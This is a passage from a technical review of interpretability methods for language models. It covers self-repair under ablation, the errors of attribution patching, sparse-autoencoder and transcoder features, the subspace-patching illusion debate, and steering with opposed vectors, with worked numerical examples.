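Ablating an entire attention layer is a large change, so Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time. They used ordinary text instead of factual prompts, running Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the type of text it was trained on, and also tested other models. For each head, they examined the 2 percent of tokens on which its direct score was highest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a head that had been supporting the correct word raised that word's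 logit.

Some of these heads are in the last layer of a model that runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so no later component can respond to them. The only remaining source of repair is the final normalisation. With S for the scale by which it divides the stream before ablation and S′ for the scale afterwards,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct score

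Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct score is 0.5, and ablation shortens the stream by 2 percent, so that S/S′ is about 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The small change in length offsets more than half of the loss because it rescales the whole logit, not just the head's part.

How often ablating a head lowers the normalisation scale depends on the type of ablation. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91 percent of the tokens with the head's highest direct scores under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed.

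Across many layers, they estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, but they treat this as a rough indication. Before averaging, they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 percent. This turns negative values into zero, so random variation around zero would also produce a positive average. In places the paper describes the 30 percent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

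#### Erasing neurons inside a supportive MLP

To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where that MLP repaired the most. On most of these tokens, the neuron with the largest repair had been lowering the correct word's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole often raised that logit strongly, so its total score did not show that some of its neurons were cancelling the head's effect.

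A few neurons often account for a large part of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 MLP neurons per layer, the most important neuron made up for 10 percent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 percent of the tokens. Picking the largest of thousands of changes after the fact will also turn up some large values by chance. The paper also reports that many small changes in other neurons cancelled one another.

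Rushing and Nanda offer a tentative explanation, which they call iterative inference. Under this hypothesis, each layer reduces the error remaining in the current estimate of the answer, so a later layer can correct an error that an earlier one leaves. In support, they found that adding some heads' outputs to those same heads' inputs lowered the heads' direct scores, as if the error had already been reduced. As evidence against it, they note that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that copy information from the previous token.

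The scaling experiments by Patrawala and colleagues are consistent with a layer that adjusts an amount towards a target. Such a layer would cancel contributions in normal use and compensate only when an experimenter removes something, so the same mechanism may produce both erasure and repair.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive when the components are small. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to Kramár and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the chosen output score L with respect to every activation. If a component's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the altered one, the estimated effect of the replacement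 is

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Attribution patching is a linear approximation. It's exact if the score changes linearly as the activation moves from a to a′, but the softmaxes, MLPs and normalisations in the rest of the network are nonlinear. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported only weak agreement with activation patching (R² = 0.27) in an early check on connections between components.

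A common failure of gradient-based patching estimates occurs when an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token. A small change to a query or key then barely affects the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full replacement would shift the head's attention to another token. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps.

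#### How cancellation hides an effect

The second failure they describe is more relevant to opposed contributions. In the reactive example, removing the writer has a direct effect of −3 and an indirect effect of +2.4, for a total of −0.6. Suppose the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but 10 percent too high for the indirect effect, at +2.64. The estimated total is then −0.36, an error of 40 percent. An overestimate of 25 percent would make the estimated total zero and put the writer at the bottom of the ranking.

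Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In the pass that blocks the canceller's layer, nothing offsets the writer's direct effect, so the writer's estimate is −3.

Suppose the ordinary estimate is zero and the model has four layers. The passes then give 0, −3, 0 and 0, and the final score is 3/3 = 1. The score is no longer zero, but it overstates the writer's effect, which is actually 0.6 in size. In a model with 36 layers, the same calculation gives 3/35, or 0.09. GradDrop thus prevents an effect from vanishing, but it can still greatly underestimate the effect when only one layer cancels it.

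Kramár and colleagues tested the method on neurons in Pythia-12B, using a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and an altered version about Beijing and China. For the three most serious omissions that GradDrop corrected, the ratios of direct effect to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have any direct effect. The writer in the example has a ratio of 5. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation that hid it must have been between indirect routes.

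The benefit was smaller when the scores were averaged over many prompts, because whether a component's effects cancel tends to depend on the prompt. The averages use absolute values, so effects with opposite signs on different prompts don't cancel, but the scores no longer distinguish components that write a contribution from components that cancel one.

#### Estimating the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change and little of it to the patched component's own nonlinearity. They add the next term of the Taylor series, which describes how the gradient itself changes along the replacement. With δ for a′ − a and H for the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

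δ · ∂L/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ

The extra term needs only one more backward pass. If it is large relative to the first term, the estimate may be inaccurate. This ratio tends to be large when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because the first term is then small. On Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89 percent of those that were wrong by more than half, though only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

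One example is head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2, which detects repeated tokens in the name task. Activation patching ranked it seventh among the model's heads. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

The correction helps more on some tasks than others. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five most important components as a share of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error on the name task fell from 20 to 8 percent, and to 4 percent when they split the replacement into five smaller steps. On factual recall, it fell only from 53 to 49 percent, even with five steps. With enough steps, the estimate should converge on the exact effect, so either the score changes very abruptly during the replacement or the two methods measure slightly different things.

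Even perfect estimates for single components wouldn't show whether two components react to each other. In the reactive example, the score is linear in each removal taken separately, so the gradient gives exactly −0.6 for the writer and +2.4 for the canceller. These sum to +1.8, which is 2.4 above the effect of removing both. Zhang and Wang point out that patching components together adds a term for every pair, and that the number of calculations needed to measure these terms grows with the square of the number of components.

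### What a high correlation can hide

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, September 2026) compares the measured effect of patching each of Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120 heads with the estimate from attribution patching. The model had to complete abstract patterns of words, such as AAABAAA, which should continue with B. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues patched each head's average output from intact prompts into prompts with scrambled patterns and measured how much the probability of the right word rose.

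The Pearson correlation was 0.983, but the Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, was 0.60. The two methods shared 95 percent of their top 20 heads and 91 percent of their top 150.

A Pearson correlation depends mostly on the largest values, while a Spearman correlation weights every head equally. Suppose five heads have true effects of 10, 5, 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the estimates are 10, 5, −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The Pearson correlation is above 0.999 even though two of the five estimates have the wrong sign. The Spearman correlation is 0.60.

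The figures from Llama-3.1-70B therefore support using the shortcut to find the heads with the largest positive effects, which is what Pinier and colleagues needed, but not to determine the order or signs of the small effects. A head whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel has a small total effect, so its rank is unreliable even if it writes a large vector.

Pinier and colleagues rank heads from the most positive effect to the most negative, which puts strong cancellers, the heads that substantially lower the right word's probability, near the bottom. If the overlap figures use the same order, they don't measure how well the shortcut finds these heads. The paper also cautions that a check on one model doesn't establish the same accuracy for the other 16 models in the study.

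### Patching a whole layer

If two heads in one layer contribute +3 and −2.9 to a logit, removing the whole layer changes the logit by only −0.1, which can be hard to distinguish from noise. In Laya, replacing all 16 heads of a layer had little effect, although blocking attention to option names in that layer had a larger effect than doing so in any other layer.

The same problem affects searches that start with large groups. To save computation, Kramár and colleagues tried patching fixed blocks of components, then testing the members of the blocks with the largest effects first. A block whose members cancel each other would come near the end, so a search that stopped early would never test those members individually.

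Breaking a layer into heads helps only if the effects are large enough to measure. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied how Gemma-2-9B-it chooses between the numbers 2 and 3 when the prompt attaches pleasure to 2 or pain to 3. They took the difference between the average activations on pleasure and pain prompts as a direction, and ablated only the part of each output along it. At layer 14, ablating all the heads this way lowered the logit of "2" relative to "3" by 0.063, while ablating head 2 alone raised it by 0.063. Each effect is probably a single rounding step, because every patching and ablation result they report for this layer is a multiple of 1/16, or 0.0625. The opposite signs are therefore weak evidence that head 2 opposes the rest of its layer.

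### How the metric can reverse a verdict

Bianco and Shiller also added the pleasure-minus-pain direction to the output of head 2 at varying strengths. As the strength increased, the probability of "2" tended to rise when calculated over only "2" and "3" (a correlation of +0.88), but had a weak tendency to fall when calculated over the whole vocabulary (−0.23).

This can happen when an intervention also promotes a third token. Suppose "2", "3" and one other token start with equal logits, and an intervention adds 1 to "2", nothing to "3" and 2 to the other token. The probability of "2" falls from 33 to 24 percent, but its share of the combined probability of "2" and "3" rises from 50 to 73 percent. The head therefore opposes "2" when measured by probability, but supports it when measured relative to "3". The relative measure is the right one for explaining the choice between the two numbers,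 but not for explaining why the model answers with a number at all.

Average margin and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. When Wang removed the writers and cancellers together on the modular task in Pythia-410M, the right label's average margin fell by 0.14 nats but accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points. For example, if the margins on three prompts change from −0.1, −0.1 and 2 to 0.1, 0.1 and 1.4, the average falls from 0.60 to 0.53, while the number of right answers rises from one to three.

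A logit difference suits attribution patching because it is linear in the final logits. However, Kramár and colleagues note that it depends on the second token, which may be a poor choice when several continuations are plausible. They instead used the log-probability of the correct token, which accounts for every competing token but levels off as that token's probability approaches 1.

### Tests suited to opposed parts

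To test for opposition within a layer, a researcher needs a signed score for each head and MLP, and should follow up on the most negative scores as well as the most positive. Four runs per candidate pair measure the output with both parts intact, with each one removed, and with both removed. A fifth run removes the writer but holds the canceller at its original output, to show whether the canceller reacts to the removal. In the example, removing the writer lowers the output by 3 with a fixed canceller, but by only 0.6 with a reactive one.

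Repeating these runs with mean or resample ablation shows how much of the opposition is constant. Fixing the normalisation scale removes the rescaling. Researchers should choose the metric before the runs and do the final test on prompts they did not use to select the heads.

The drop in accuracy from an ablation also needs to be compared with the drop from removing random components. Pinier and colleagues removed the 800 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that attended most distinctively to the odd word in a sequence, and accuracy fell from 71.5 to 63.5 percent. Removing 800 random heads typically brought accuracy below 50 percent, so the smaller drop does not show that the selected heads are especially important for the task. The random sets matched the selected heads in number but not in layer, which they list as a limitation.

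The last step is to check for components that the first screening missed. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of components and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. This gives a statistical bound on the largest effect they could have overlooked, but it assumes that effects add up. If each subset includes each component with 10 percent probability, the method estimates the effects in the reactive example as −0.84 for the writer and +2.16 for the canceller, instead of −0.6 and +2.4. Smaller subsets reduce this error, but each component then appears in fewer of them, so the test needs more runs.

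## Attributing behaviour to features and single directions

Patching can identify the heads and MLPs that affect a prediction, but most of these components take part in many unrelated behaviours. To attribute behaviour more precisely, researchers split activations into features, which are directions that are each meant to represent one concept. Unlike heads, which are defined by the architecture, features depend on the method and data used to find them.

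### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to find differences between language models, sets out the two standard steps. For an activation x,

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), then x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each feature has an activation fᵢ of zero or more. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions dᵢ. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most activations at zero, for example by penalising their sum (an L1 penalty) or by letting only the k largest be active (TopK). The reconstruction is not perfect, so the full split has an error term ε:

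x = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + ε

When x is a state of the residual stream, the features describe the total, regardless of which components wrote it. A feature's input, like a neuron's, can still be split into one signed term per component. If a head adds 3 to this input, the MLP subtracts 2.4 and the bias subtracts 1, the sum is −0.4 and the feature is inactive, even though the head and the MLP wrote large opposing amounts along the direction it reads.

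A transcoder imitates an MLP. It reads the MLP's input and learns to reproduce its output as a sparse sum of features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x_ℓ for the stream that layer ℓ's features read and y_ℓ for the MLP's output,

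a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ), then ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k

JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖wᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where wᵢ is all of feature i's output vectors strung together. Because tanh levels off, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly.

A cross-layer transcoder can reconstruct part of layer 20's output from features that read the stream at layer 5. Two opposing features listed under the same layer may therefore not be opposing contributions from that layer of the model.

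### Signed edges and error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use the CLT to draw an attribution graph for one prompt. The nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. They add each error back to the reconstruction and freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values for that prompt. The result reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly, and features interact linearly until each one's own threshold. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

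A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

The weight w_{s→t} measures how strongly the source's output affects the target's input, summed over all linear paths between them. The target's input is the sum of its incoming edges.

Feature activations are never negative, so a feature's edge has the same sign as its weight. Suppose a target has a threshold of 1. One feature, with activation 6 and weight 0.5, gives it an edge of +3. Another, with activation 4 and weight −0.5, gives it an inhibitory edge of −2, and an error node gives +0.4. The total input is 1.4, which is above the threshold, so the target is active.

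For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", an 18-layer research model gives "basketball" a probability of 65 percent. One path in the graph starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes basketball, football and other sports. Another starts at "Michael Jordan" and leads to basketball features, which have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". The logit for "football" therefore receives both positive and negative contributions.

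Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so if an error node lowers a logit by 2, the graph shows the suppression but we can't trace it further back.

Inhibition is also hard to see when it keeps its target inactive. If the inhibitory edge in the example were −2.6, the target's input would be 0.8, below its threshold. Because the graph contains only active features, it would then omit both the target and the inhibitory edge.

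Erasure can also disappear because an edge adds up what a feature writes at every layer before the target. If a feature writes +2 along some direction at layer 10 and −2 at layer 11, its edge to a target at layer 15 that reads this direction is zero, although its edge to a target at layer 11 that reads the same direction is +2.

Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts. The dot product of one feature's output vectors with another's encoder gives a fixed weight V_ij, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. They therefore multiplied V_ij by E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ], which is the source's average activation weighted by the target's. They warn that this handles inhibition poorly. Under this formula, a feature that always silences its target gets a weight of zero, because the two are never active together.

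### How much the features miss

Ameisen and colleagues tested the CLT without the added errors by replacing every MLP in the 18-layer model with it. They used prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Their largest CLT, with 10 million features, gave the same top token as the original model on 50 percent of these prompts.

The features may capture more or less than half of the computation. Small errors compound from layer to layer and can change the top token when the original model gave several tokens similar probabilities. A replacement model can also reach the same token through different computations. The figure comes from one small model in March 2025, so it is a poor guide to newer or larger dictionaries.

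Besides the reconstruction error, the graphs leave out why a head attends where it does, because the method freezes attention. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on the attention weights. Pruning a graph to a readable size cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and the behaviour the graph explains by another 20 percent.

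Researchers check an attribution graph by changing features in the original model and comparing the result with the graph's predictions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 in "36+59=". The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. These tests keep the attention weights fixed, so they can't detect errors caused by freezing those weights.

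Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method, with results on Neuronpedia.

Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer removes part of what a layer writes. Some features may therefore represent content that is about to be removed, which might be another reason, besides errors, that features are hard to interpret.

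### When directions overlap

Suppose a stream has two dimensions and two directions of interest, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6). One head writes d₁ and another writes −d₂. The state is

d₁ − d₂ = (0.2, −0.6)

The true coefficients are +1 and −1, but the projections are

(0.2, −0.6) · (1, 0) = 0.2 and (0.2, −0.6) · (0.8, 0.6) = −0.2

The directions have a cosine of 0.8, so most of what one head writes cancels what the other writes, and each projection is only a fifth of the true size.

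A probe vector can recover a direction's true coefficient if it has a dot product of 1 with that direction and 0 with the other. The vector (1, −1.33) meets this condition for d₁, and its dot product with the state is 1. For d₂, the vector is (0, 1.67), which gives −1.

An SAE whose dictionary contains only d₁ and d₂ can't use a coefficient of −1, because its activations are never negative. Its best reconstruction is 0.2 × d₁, with an error of (0, −0.6).

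| | d₁ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Amount written | +1 | −1 |
| Projection of the state | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Probe that ignores the other direction | +1 | −1 |
| Best non-negative dictionary coefficients | 0.2 | 0 |

These readings are all valid because they measure different things. If d₁ is a token's output direction, the projection of 0.2 measures the state's effect on that token's logit. The probe estimates how much of d₁ the components wrote, if its training data let it separate the two directions. The dictionary coefficient is the amount of a feature that best reconstructs the state given the other available features, so it can change when the dictionary does.

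### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Adding −d₂ to the dictionary lets the SAE reconstruct the state in this example without error, using two activations of 1. But a dictionary with a unit vector along (0.2, −0.6) can reconstruct it just as well with a single activation of 0.63, which is sparser and has a lower L1 penalty. If the heads usually write d₁ and −d₂ together, training will tend to favour a single feature for their sum, which doesn't show that the two contributions were opposed.

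Even SAEs trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. These differences appeared in several layers of three models. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to split up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model really uses. Similarly, the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

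The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, since a larger one may split a concept into several narrower features. Barez and colleagues list splitting among the known failures of SAEs, along with duplicated features and absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a more general one should cover. In the "DAG" example, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. They grouped the features by hand because all three promote the same later features. No automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed, so the units of their simplified graphs depend partly on the analyst's judgement.

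If adding a feature's direction lowers a token's logit, that result holds whether or not another SAE finds the same feature. Calling it "the" direction for suppressing the token is harder to justify, because two vectors can change a logit by the same amount even when their cosine similarity is negative.

The choice of direction can also reverse a finding about opposition. In Vicidomini's study, the sign of an MLP's score changed with the layer used to fit the truth direction. A claim about a feature is stronger if the same result appears with several seeds and dictionary sizes. If the individual features don't match, the researcher can still check whether a group of related features has the same combined effect in each dictionary.

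### When patching a part does more than patching the whole

Patching is an imperfect way to choose between candidate directions. Subspace patching replaces an activation's component along one or more directions with the component from another run, and leaves the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the directions so that this patch produces the desired output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

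They construct a small network that turns a number x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and computes the output

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so only h₃ carries the signal from input to output. The example applies to a transformer if we treat h₁ and h₂ as an MLP's neurons and h₃ as the residual stream that bypasses it.

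Suppose the current input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5. Patching the whole MLP changes (h₁, h₂) from (1, 0) to (5, 0), and the output stays at 1. Patching only along (1, 1)/√2 gives (3, 2), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. Because this direction combines h₁ and h₂, patching along it turns the difference in h₁ between the two inputs into a change in h₂, which changes the output.

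The construction can also be written as two opposed parts. The difference between the MLP's activations is

(4, 0) = (2, 2) + (2, −2)

The first part raises the output by 4 and the second lowers it by 4. Patching one direction copies the first part and leaves out the second. But the network doesn't compute these parts separately. They come from the choice of axes, as with the arbitrary vector w in the section on splitting a hidden state.

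#### The result in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the name task from the section on attention heads. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names, and later heads read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and earlier work had found no significant role for it.

The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the correct name's logit lead over the repeated name. At 100 percent the lead is gone, and a negative value means the lead grew.

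| Patched activation | Reduction in lead | Answers changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found by DAS in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part of it that doesn't | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found by DAS in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect on its output. Within these dimensions, DAS can easily find a direction along which activations differ between prompts and combine it with one that affects the output. Patching either part of the learned direction alone has little effect.

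Makelov and colleagues still recommend subspace patching in the residual stream, because such illusions are less likely there. They consider the direction in the stream a faithful representation of name order.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the patch reveals a fact about how the network represents information and that "illusion" is the wrong word for it.

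Their main technical argument concerns the test that compares a direction with its effective part. They apply it to h₃ in the small network, treating all three hidden values as one layer. This direction carries the signal, but part of it has no effect on the output. When they patch only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output goes from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

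That result depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line the remainder spans, which is the same as first scaling it to length 1. The output then reaches the full 5 and h₃ passes. A footnote in the reply states that this scaling would increase the loss, but in this network it removes the loss. The mixed direction also passes the scaled test, because only one direction can affect the output of a network with a single output. The small network is therefore too simple to show whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones.

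Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers, which they count as finding nothing. In their replication, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed 70 percent of answers, and one in the MLP changed 4 percent. They point out that a name's lead can halve without changing the answer, for example if its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average lead in GPT-2 small is about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Reducing that lead by 46.7 percent leaves odds of about 6 to 1, which is a real effect even if the top answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share this signal, and that three effects of this size would change the answer.

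The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass this test just by producing the second answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction represents anything more general.

Whether the first result is an illusion depends on how much importance one gives to the boundaries between components. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden layer of their small network makes the mixed direction the faithful one. In a transformer, the same rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate in the model's architecture.

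#### Where the dispute stands

The two sides overlap somewhat. The references of *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) list Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, as an author of the original paper's 2024 conference version. Christopher Potts, who also co-authored the reply, later worked on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which treats dormant pathways as part of a wider problem.

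Grant and colleagues found that patching along a mean difference, SAE reconstruction and a version of DAS all produce activations unlike those in normal runs. Combining parts of two ordinary states can also produce such activations. If a class of states fills a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), outside the circle. They call such a shift harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, and stress that whether it is harmful depends on the claim being made. Patching along the MLP direction in GPT-2 small supports the claim that a patch can change the prediction, but not that the model normally uses this direction to make it.

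Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction, as the (2, −2) did above. In GPT-2 small, patching the whole MLP has an effect of −8 percent and patching one direction has an effect of 46.7 percent, which implies an effect of about −55 percent for the rest if the approximation holds.

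On one sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a single direction in the final state moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. Much of this excess comes from how distributed alignment search (DAS) is trained. Its objective always rewards a larger effect, so it selects directions whose effect the rest of the state opposes, and patching only the direction leaves out that opposition. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the whole input.

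This also applies to the residual stream. The direction that Makelov and colleagues present as a success reduced the lead by 140.7 percent, while patching the whole stream reduced it by 123.6 percent. The excess is far smaller than in the MLP and doesn't make the direction false, but it also isn't evidence that the direction isolates name order better than the whole stream does. Patching the stream is therefore a useful precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that a direction isolates the intended feature.

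An alternative is to choose directions without optimising for their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, then patches them in the residual stream. The paper argues that this avoids the illusion because parts that vary independently can be recombined without producing unusual states. Whole-state patching is still needed as a comparison, because independence in the data doesn't determine what later layers do with each part.

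### What probing and steering establish

The small network also shows why neither probing nor steering can establish that a model uses a direction. A probe that reads h₁ recovers x perfectly, but h₁ has no effect on the output. Adding 1 to h₂ raises the output by 2, but h₂ is zero on every input, so the network never uses it.

Real models can also contain decodable information that they don't use. Wu and colleagues cite a study of neurons in GPT-2 XL whose activations correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on predictions in tasks involving that concept. A probe may detect information left over from an earlier step, or a property that only correlates with the one the model uses.

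Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. If adding a "formality" vector makes the text more formal, that direction can influence formality under those conditions, but the model may normally control formality through a different direction. Unlike probing, steering tests whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, but it does so on activations that the experimenter has altered.

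Stronger steering widens this gap. If a direction's projection usually lies between −2 and 2, adding 20 moves it far outside its normal range. Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments multiply feature activations by up to 15. Later layers may partly cancel an added vector, as adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output, and this might be one reason steering often needs to be strong.

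To test whether the model relies on a direction, a researcher can mean-ablate the projection onto it. If the model does rely on it, this should change the behaviour more than ablating a random direction with the same amount of variation. In the small network, removing the variation in h₁ or h₂ would not change the output, while removing it from h₃ would make the output constant. A small effect is harder to interpret in a large model, because self-repair or another copy of the information may compensate for the ablation.

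### Two opposed steering vectors at once

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Creative Collision*, a workshop paper at the ICML 2026 conference, steered a model with two vectors of opposed meaning. They took the average activation on 100 passages based on Steven Spielberg's films and subtracted the average on 100 neutral passages. They did the same for Martin Scorsese's films, which they chose for their darker moral tone. With both vectors scaled to length 1, they added

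λ × [(1 − α) × Spielberg + α × Scorsese]

to layers 20 to 38 of a 40-layer, 14-billion-parameter model. For each combination of strength λ and mixture α, the model wrote 50 short scenes about a moral choice.

The vectors have opposed meanings, but their cosine at layer 28 is +0.29, so they don't point in opposite directions. Sahoo and Shenk suggest that they may be opposite poles of one moral axis, but opposite poles would have a cosine of −1. A simple explanation that fits is that the vectors have a shared part and an opposed part, as in (0.80, 0.60) and (0.80, −0.60). The shared part might represent cinematic writing, since both vectors use the same neutral baseline. An equal mixture would then be (0.80, 0), which keeps the shared part and cancels the opposed part.

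When the model was steered with mixtures of a Spielberg vector and a Scorsese vector, a style classifier identified the text as Spielberg's with near certainty for mixtures up to half Scorsese, and with a probability of 0.97 at three-quarters Scorsese. With the Scorsese vector alone, the probability was 0.49. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that the Spielberg direction dominates, but they don't report the classifier's score for the model's unsteered text. If the classifier already identifies that text as Spielberg's, the result may reflect the classifier or the model's usual style rather than one vector suppressing the other.

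They also argue for dominance by saying that the mixture is equally similar to both vectors at α = 0.4, but their own formula gives α = 0.5, as it must for two vectors of equal length.

The mixtures did seem to damage the text less. At λ = 2, the text's perplexity under the unsteered model (lower means more predictable) was about 8 to 9 for mixtures that were a quarter or half Scorsese, against roughly 20 and 28 for the pure vectors. As Sahoo and Shenk explain, an equal mixture has a length of only 0.80, so it steers the model less strongly. Predictable text also isn't necessarily good. At high strengths, these mixtures produced sentences averaging 280 to 305 tokens, which is also hard to reconcile with the study's limit of 200 tokens per scene.

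Moral tone did not change steadily from one pole to the other. At λ = 1, it was darkest (−0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1) when the mixture was a quarter Scorsese, and close to zero with Scorsese alone. Yet adding the Scorsese vector at layer 28 alone shifted the tone by −0.50. At λ = 1.5, the score was near zero for every mixture, probably because the text had become too disordered to classify.

Comparing mixed and pure steering vectors of the same length, with an unsteered run as a baseline, would show whether the two directions interact beyond the effect of changing how much of each is added. Determining whether the model's own components write these directions in opposition to each other requires a separate measurement of those components' contributions in an unsteered run.
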